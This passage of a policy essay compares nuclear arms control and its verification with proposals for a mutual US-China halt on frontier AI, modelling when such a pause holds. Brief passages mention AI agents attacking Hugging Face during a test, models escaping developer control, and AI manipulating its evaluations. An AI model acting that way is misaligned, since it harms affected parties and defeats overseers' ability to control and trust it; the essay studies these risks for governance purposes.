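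Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up. Later events made these decisions look less attractive. Russia invaded Ukraine despite promising to respect its borders, and Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was overthrown and killed in 2011 after Western countries intervened against him.

### Did the treaty or American power do the work?

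The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues against copying the treaty because of its record. It says that there were five recognised nuclear powers when countries ratified the treaty, and that four more countries have acquired the bomb since. It argues that American protection did far more than the treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

The count of four depends on when Israel got its weapons. Israel has never confirmed that it has any, but most historians think it assembled its first devices just before the war of June 1967, a year before the treaty opened for signature and almost three years before it came into force. On that dating, only three of today's nuclear powers acquired the bomb after the treaty: India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa did too, so the count of new nuclear powers since 1970 is still four, but it includes South Africa instead of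 Israel.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and South Africa joined only after dismantling its bombs. North Korea is the only country to have built a bomb after joining. It joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, using nuclear technology it had acquired as a member. The IAEA has also found Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria in breach of their inspection agreements, but none of the four has built a bomb.

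That record may overstate the treaty's effect, because the countries most determined to get a bomb had good reason not to join. Comparing the periods before and after the treaty avoids part of this problem. Six countries acquired nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1967, or one about every four years. Four have done so in the 58 years since the treaty opened for signature, or one about every 15 years, even though the technology became easier to obtain. The spread slowed, but this comparison can't show how much the treaty contributed.

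American power best explains why South Korea and Taiwan stopped pursuing nuclear weapons. It explains less about Argentina and Brazil, which the United States had tried to restrain for years before the two countries reached their own agreement. It also explains less about Sweden, which was officially neutral, and South Africa, which had no American security guarantee.

The treaty and American pressure reinforced each other. Inspectors provided evidence that other governments could use, and a country that gave up the bomb could point to a rule that bound its neighbours as well. The Soviet Union supported the rule too, partly to keep West Germany from getting a bomb, so the United States wasn't enforcing it alone. But an American security guarantee works only if allies believe in it. The Washington Free Beacon reports that an overwhelming majority of South Koreans want their country to have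 nuclear weapons, and attributes this to doubts about American support.

### Limiting what satellites could count

The United States and the Soviet Union didn't agree to limit the size of their nuclear forces until 1972, 23 years after the first Soviet test. By then each had thousands of warheads. They did ban some weapons before anyone had deployed them, such as nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, but neither country had much use for those. No agreement prevented the race to build atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs or long-range missiles.

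In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers on both sides, but the Soviet Union refused the inspections it wanted. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that similar talks, known as SALT I, succeeded in 1972 because spy satellites had made inspections unnecessary. It also helped that the Soviet Union, which a freeze in 1964 would have kept far behind, had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States by 1972.

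| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile silos, submarine launch tubes and missile defences | Satellites and other intelligence |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | Satellites, visits to bases, and inspectors stationed outside one factory in each country |
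| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, under agreed counting rules | Satellites, exchanges of data and inspections |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Satellites, exchanges of data and up to 18 inspections a year |

SALT I, the first agreement, limited launchers because satellites could detect them. A silo is a large hole that takes months to dig, and a missile submarine has to go to sea. The United States and the Soviet Union promised not to hide these weapons or interfere with each other's satellites. But satellites couldn't detect how many warheads were inside a missile, and SALT I did not limit warheads. Both sides fitted more of them to each missile, so the number of long-range warheads rose sharply while launchers stayed within the limits.

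Intermediate-range missiles posed a different problem because trucks could move them at night. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. A narrower arrangement solved this by letting inspectors watch the exit of one missile factory, where a sensor showed whether a missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also come to suspect that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991.

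New START used a similar method to count warheads. Inspectors chose a missile, and the host country covered each of its warheads before opening the missile's nose. The inspectors could then count the covered objects without seeing how they worked.

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). By the beginning of 2026, it had fallen 83 percent, to about 12,187.

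| Country | Warheads, including retired ones |
|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 |
| United States | 5,042 |
| China | 620 |
| France | 370 |
| Britain | 225 |
| India | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 |
| Israel | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 |

Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the decline in warheads took place in the 1990s, though officials often credit arms control for it. The end of the Cold War made large arsenals less useful, and some of the biggest cuts came from the exchange between Bush and Gorbachev. None of the agreements in the table required either country to destroy warheads under inspection. The agreements made reductions in missiles and bombers more predictable and gave each country confidence that the other was making them too, but they came late and probably caused only part of the decline in warheads.

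### Why honest countries refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman explain why even a country that isn't cheating might keep inspectors out. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter violations, but they may also reveal weaknesses that an enemy could use in a war.

Their model shows how much a rival needs to see. If a country tries to arm secretly, it has a chance λ of succeeding in each period. If it hasn't succeeded yet, the other side has a chance τ of catching it. S is the most the country can lose if the agreement collapses, G is what it gains by having the weapon rather than being caught and punished without it, and k is the cost of trying. Leaving out a discount for future periods, an agreement can hold without inspections if:

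[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side is the expected loss from cheating, which includes successful attempts because they also come to light and end the agreement. The right side is the temptation to cheat. With illustrative values of S = 4, G = 10 and k = 0.2, if an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the other party needs at least an 11 percent chance of catching an unfinished attempt. If the chance of success is 20 percent, the required chance of catching one rises to 31 percent. Weapons that a country can build quickly are therefore much harder to limit.

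If intelligence can't provide that much warning, the country has to admit inspectors. But the inspectors may give the other side so much military information that it would rather attack or resume the arms race than keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection can deter cheating without revealing that much.

The battleship limits of the 1920s fit this explanation well. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, so spies and newspapers were enough to monitor the agreement. They would not have been enough for limits on aircraft and armies, because a country could quickly convert civilian factories and call up trained men. Inspections might have worked, but British officials feared that inspectors would expose how few supplies Britain had and make France doubt Britain's promise to protect it.

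Iraq is the most troubling case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The organisation that hid the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search some of his palaces. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think there would have been no war if inspections hadn't endangered the regime. That is plausible but hard to prove, because some American leaders wanted Saddam gone for other reasons, and Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

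Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that could make the trade-off easier:

- A neutral inspector could report only whether a country was complying, though both sides would have to trust it not to leak.
- Better sensors could let rivals check from outside, as satellites did.
- More open societies are easier to monitor without inspectors.

### After New START

By 2026, New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, although it said it would stay within the limits. Russia's last declaration, from September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, on 540 missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*.

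New START expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits in place, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Lewis and Stein mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two countries talked (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). When the six months ended in August, Kommersant's source said there was no dialogue. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks were overdue (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

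It is too early to see how the expiry has affected the arsenals. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the number of warheads available to the world's armed forces rose by about 130 during 2025, to 9,745, but this increase came before the treaty ended. Without inspections and exchanges of data, each government has to rely more on its own intelligence to know whether the other is adding warheads to its missiles.

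On November 19, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement included no steps towards limits, and the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable. China had long refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia made deep cuts, but Xi didn't repeat that condition in a statement released before the meeting.

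Trump said that morning that when he asks China to stop building nuclear weapons, it asks in return whether the United States would give up 2,000 of its own. He called such a cut "a hard thing". Even after it, the United States would have almost five times as many warheads as China has now.

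## What nuclear control can and cannot teach about halting AI

The nuclear agreements that lasted let each government monitor the other and left each with enough weapons to stay secure if the other cheated. An agreement to halt AI would need substitutes for both safeguards.

American officials already draw heavily on nuclear history when discussing AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons argues that such analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

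### Comparing AI with the bomb

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Effect on the case for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to the maker | Mostly accidents and an enemy's reply | The model may escape its developer's control | Strengthens it, even for one country alone |
| Who builds it | Governments, for military use | Private companies, for a large civilian market | Weakens it, because stopping costs more |
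| Copying | Every bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium | A stolen model works on any suitable chips | Strengthens the case for stopping early |
| What inspectors can count | Uranium, plutonium and the plants that make them | Chips and data centres | Strengthens the case for a mutual halt |
| Value of a small lead | Limited in practice | Unknown | Weakens the case for halting alone if leads grow |
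| Deterrence | Each side could retaliate after an attack | No proven equivalent | Weakens the case for halting alone |

Physicists could calculate that an atomic bomb would almost certainly not ignite the atmosphere and destroy its makers. Nobody can do a similar calculation for an AI model, because developers don't write its aims directly. A secret AI project is therefore more dangerous to the country that runs it than a secret stock of warheads would be. A government that understood this would have a selfish reason to keep to a halt, unless it trusted its own engineers to control the model.

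Private ownership makes a halt harder to start. Poneman (2024) argues in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that governments have lost the chance to monopolise AI as they monopolised the bomb. Companies have investors to repay, and a halt would keep them from developing their next products. But private ownership also makes cheating on a halt harder to hide. Unlike Soviet weapons scientists, Anthropic's employees can resign and criticise the company in public, as Jacob Coxon did in September.

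Even with the help of spies, the Soviet Union had to make its own plutonium for its first bomb, but a thief who copies an AI model needs only enough chips to run it. A leader that races ahead may therefore be building the next model for its rival too. It is also important to stop before a dangerous model exists, because inspectors can watch a country dismantle a warhead but can't be sure that it has deleted every copy of a model.

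The largest AI supercomputers are easier to find than bomb material because of their scale. Nuclear inspectors worry about the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, whereas these supercomputers contain more than 100,000 chips and use as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). But the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics, while the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls as algorithms improve. A limit on computing power that was strict in 2026 could be too loose by 2030, so an AI treaty would need regular revision.

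Nuclear history is somewhat reassuring about small leads. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and couldn't make Stalin accept its plan for controlling them. But AI, unlike warheads, already helps to build better AI. The 1940s would be a poor guide if that feedback let a leader pull steadily further ahead, which it hasn't yet done.

Once both superpowers had missiles on submarines, neither could destroy the other's forces in a surprise attack. A few dozen hidden missiles would have changed little, so arms control could work despite some cheating. A hidden AI project might matter far more if it could produce a sudden jump in capability. Nuclear weapons would still deter an ordinary invasion by a country with better AI, but Amodei doubts they would deter a takeover through propaganda or surveillance.

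### Who decides to build and release a model

Gibbons thinks the nuclear analogy is useful for showing the danger of giving one person too much responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic can decide to release models that people might later misuse in ways that harm millions. But she also quotes two experts who find "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world to releasing a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve.

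That difference is a good reason not to copy nuclear rules when deciding which models to release. It matters less for a halt, because a halt would leave existing models in use. Nuclear technology also had a partial equivalent in exported civilian reactors, such as the one that produced India's plutonium. A model can also do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test.

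The comparison with presidential authority fails when the person in charge is cautious. A president can prevent a launch by refusing to order it, but a chief executive who refuses to build a model only leaves the decision to competitors. This supports a rule that binds every developer, and it fits Gibbons's conclusion that the US government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

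She also seems right to distrust the Manhattan Project as a model. The phrase suggests that an enemy is close behind and that winning will end the danger. The wartime project no longer had a rival by 1942, and its success started a longer race.

### From a partial halt to a mutual one

In Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and bans research that advances towards superintelligence. Irving's conditional halt could be a first step towards such a treaty:

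1. The leader prepares monitoring equipment and opens its own companies to outside evaluators.
2. It halts for a fixed period and says what a rival would have to do to extend the halt.
3. Both countries declare their computing power, and inspectors begin to count chips.
4. The rival stops too, and both agree on when work may resume.
5. Other countries accept the same limits in return for access to AI.

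A leader can't safely halt for longer than its rival needs to catch up, and published estimates put the rival's lag at four to 16 months. Some of the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to prepare, so a leader that halted before starting to develop it would probably have to resume AI development before the equipment was ready.

Wagman, who once chaired the risk group of the international body against money laundering, suggests a more limited pact in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing much more AI research by itself or becoming better at manipulating its evaluations. If those signs appeared faster than safeguards improved, specified work would slow or pause. She accepts that nobody can verify compliance perfectly and aims to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious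 enough to deter it.

Two suspicious governments might accept this more readily than a permanent speed limit. But someone would have to measure the warning signs inside Chinese and American companies, and each government would want its own companies' results to look harmless. METR's evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress suggests that one of Wagman's signs may already be present, so a pact with strict thresholds could require both countries to slow down as soon as they signed it.

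### Checking that the other side has stopped

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to check, because frontier AI requires it. Governments could track the movement of chips or change their design to help with monitoring.

| Check | What it would reveal | What it could miss | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of computing power | How many chips a country admits to having, and where | Anything left off the list | Governments could exchange lists now |
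| Chip counts | Whether factory output and sales records match the list | Smuggled chips and gaps in old records | Possible now if inspectors get access |
| Chips that report their location | Whether someone has moved them | Tampering, and older chips without the feature | Needs suitable hardware |
| Audited data centres | Whether chips are training a forbidden model or serving customers | Work on hidden chips, and better algorithms | Monitoring equipment is one to two years away |
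| Embedded evaluators | What a developer is building before release | Secret projects elsewhere, including government ones | In place at Anthropic, but not between rival countries |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that physical inspections could begin immediately if countries allowed access to their data centres. It uses the computing power spent on pre-training as a stand-in for danger. This is fairly easy to check, but developers also make models more capable in later stages of training, so a treaty that counted only pre-training would leave a large gap.

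A declaration would mean little without inspectors to check it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* used public information about more than 500 systems but covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. Intelligence agencies would know more, but they would need records from chip factories and sellers to catch a false declaration.

Embedded evaluators could find things that counting chips would not reveal, such as a new algorithm or a model that behaves badly in tests. But evaluators chosen by an American company would not reassure China. A mutual halt would need Chinese experts in American companies and American experts in Chinese ones, which raises Coe and Vaynman's problem of inspectors who learn too much.

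Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they think the political will is missing and advances in AI could make the treaty less effective. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) also identifies workable approaches to verification. Harack expects research now to make later agreements cheaper and less intrusive. He is much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, because governments would be very reluctant to let a rival examine them. A halt to frontier training avoids that problem because it concerns large data centres.

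### Why an agreement can expire

Inspections cost money, and the need for them may grow during a halt. Gan models this with a leader and a follower who agree to stop capability work but continue safety research. The payoffs are illustrative and are the same for both countries:

| What happens | Payoff to a country |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
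| Both race | 1.0 |
| It stays paused while the other advances | 0.6 |

Each payoff is the value of surviving with a share of control, multiplied by the chance of survival, minus costs. When both pause, for example, each has a 90 percent chance of getting 3 and pays 0.2, which gives 2.5. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Monitoring can change that if it passes two tests:

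1. A cheater that the other side catches in time ends up in a race worth 1.0. If nobody catches it, it gets 3.2. For cheating to pay no better than the 2.5 from cooperation, the chance of catching it must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.
2. If inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, and the other side has w months in which to respond, the chance of catching the cheater in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Reaching 32 percent requires m to be at least 0.383/w.
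3. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will pay no more than that for monitoring. Monitoring costs each of them 27 × m, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056.
4. Both tests can be met only if w is at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months.

When the halt begins, the leader has 12 months to respond to cheating, because the follower would need that long to catch up. But both countries keep installing chips, so a secret project that began later would start with more computing power and catch up sooner, even though the visible gap hadn't changed. The catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after one year of compliance and 5.74 after two. It drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating would exceed the agreement's value to either country.

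In a longer version of the agreement, both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research. In Gan's simulation of a three-year pause, this cuts the remaining risk of catastrophe by 32 percent, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Applying the same proportional cut to the game's 10 percent risk raises the payoff for cooperating to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so the countries can sustain the agreement until month 25.5.

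| Change to the main example | Last month in which the countries can sustain cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55% of the control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
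| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | Never |

The dates depend on payoffs that nobody has measured, and Gan leaves out the military secrets that inspectors might learn. The model is more useful for showing what makes an agreement fragile. Rivals with similar resources have the least time to respond, so they need the best monitoring. Even in the main example, monitoring just good enough to deter a rational cheater would miss a secret advance 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring at the start, which would cost far more than either country would pay.

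The threat to resume work must also be believable. In the main example, restarting recovers strategic value worth 1.2 and loses 0.8 to spending and extra risk, so the leader would do it. But if a race would end in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, as in Gan's main simulation, the leader would rather stay paused and let the cheater go ahead. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, and cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4. A conditional halt has the same weakness, because the more convincingly a country argues that AI is deadly, the less its rival has to fear from its threat to resume.

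### A five-year pause

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, the most detailed scenario for a mutual slowdown so far. It presents its "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In this plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development in 2035, when AI is at about the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in the scenario.

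Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the material for Plan A, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why China might accept. It shares the American fear of losing control, and because it is behind, an enforced tie would be an improvement. The two governments would control chips in three steps:

1. They would tell the few companies that make advanced AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to the factories.
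2. They would trace existing chips through sales records and look for large data centres, which are hard to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5 percent of the chips.
3. They would move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side could monitor what the other was doing.

Both countries would then raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same pace until the pause. During the pause, AI systems as capable as the best human experts would work on alignment inside guarded data centres. Life outside the data centres would still change quickly. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the notes to an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, says only 8 percent of Americans would have paid jobs by the mid-2030s.

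Plan A's pause would last 60 months, more than twice as long as Gan's agreement lasts even with matched safety research. Extending Gan's equations to month 60 reduces the catch-up time to only about one month. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last about three years, or about three and a half with matched safety research as well. On these assumptions, the pause would collapse well before 2040.

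Gan's assumptions don't fit Plan A very well, however. Gan's cheater can use all the computing power that its secret programme would normally have, including newly installed chips, whereas under Plan A it would have only the chips that inspectors had failed to find. Suppose a country hides 1.5 percent of its chips, puts them all into research and gets no more. Under Gan's rule that quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research, the hidden project would need more than eight years to make the progress that an open programme at full speed makes in its first year. If the country hid 10 percent, it would need just over three years. A five-year pause could therefore survive if inspectors missed 1.5 percent of the chips, but perhaps not if they missed 10 percent.

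These figures are rough. Gan's example freezes AI near the start of its rapid climb, while Plan A would freeze it near the top, where a hidden copy of an expert-level model could help with research. The AI Futures Project estimates that a project with the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the team's members had different intuitions about secret projects and that "substantial uncertainty" remains.

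A government could also cheat openly by expelling the inspectors and seizing its licensed data centres. The other side would know immediately, but both sides would by then have many more chips than when the agreement began, so the race could resume at very high speed. A commenter on the project's announcement proposes limiting the chip supply instead and letting algorithms improve, and thinks this might buy 15 to 30 years. In Gan's model, that would stop the catch-up time from shrinking, but it would also give up much of the economic growth that makes Plan A attractive.

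Algorithms are harder to control than chips. Another commenter fears that researchers will find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wants to restrict the publication of new ideas. Plan A would instead make research public so that outsiders can judge its dangers. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this because people could learn which methods are frightening and stop using them. But publication would also give those methods to anyone with hidden chips. Sharing new algorithms only between the US and Chinese governments would not solve the problem, since either could secretly run them.

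Some critics call the plan's chip rules Orwellian. Alexander disputes this in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. For now, the rules would mainly affect a few factories and some very large data centres. The objection would be stronger if ordinary university computers could eventually train dangerous models. Alexander says that hidden supercomputers would then make a reliable deal impossible. He also expects political trouble to end the agreement sooner or later, as it ended New START, and concludes that the two countries should use the time it provides within a decade or two.

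### Sabotage instead of trust

If inspections fail, governments might fall back on mutual assured AI malfunction, the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can recognise, while sabotage has to come before a rival finishes its superintelligence. The attacker must therefore guess how close the rival is. The rival can also rebuild, so one successful attack might not be enough.

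The United States could also be a target. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American data centres rely on Chinese-made parts, that China could use many of these parts for surveillance or sabotage, and that replacing them would take years. Each country might therefore be able to credibly threaten the other, at least until better security left missiles as the only option, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear.

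Gan's game can be used to roughly estimate what sabotage could add to an agreement. In the main example, a cheater caught in time still gets a payoff of 1.0 from the race that follows. If sabotage left it with nothing, the required chance of catching it would fall from 32 to 22 percent, and the two countries could sustain the agreement until about month 30 instead of month 18.9. That gain is substantial, but the calculation ignores the risk that an attack on a data centre starts a war between nuclear powers. Someone would also still have to detect the cheating. Sabotage is therefore a poor substitute for inspections, which would at least reduce the chance of attacking a country that had kept to the agreement.

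### What the United States and China have agreed

When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In the official announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American government uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI, while the Chinese government uses "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

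Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By November the agenda also included model testing, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

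In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that narrow cooperation like this is worthwhile even if neither country slows down. An attack by an AI agent could spread through software that both countries use, so both benefit from containing it early. Shared tests could also help with a later halt, because the two governments would have to agree on which models were dangerous before agreeing to stop building them.

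The announcements include no limits on computing power, no chip counts and no inspectors. The closest nuclear precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. The ban on atmospheric tests followed within two months, but the first limits on the size of their nuclear forces took another nine years. At the pace of AI development in 2026, a halt delayed that long would come far too late.
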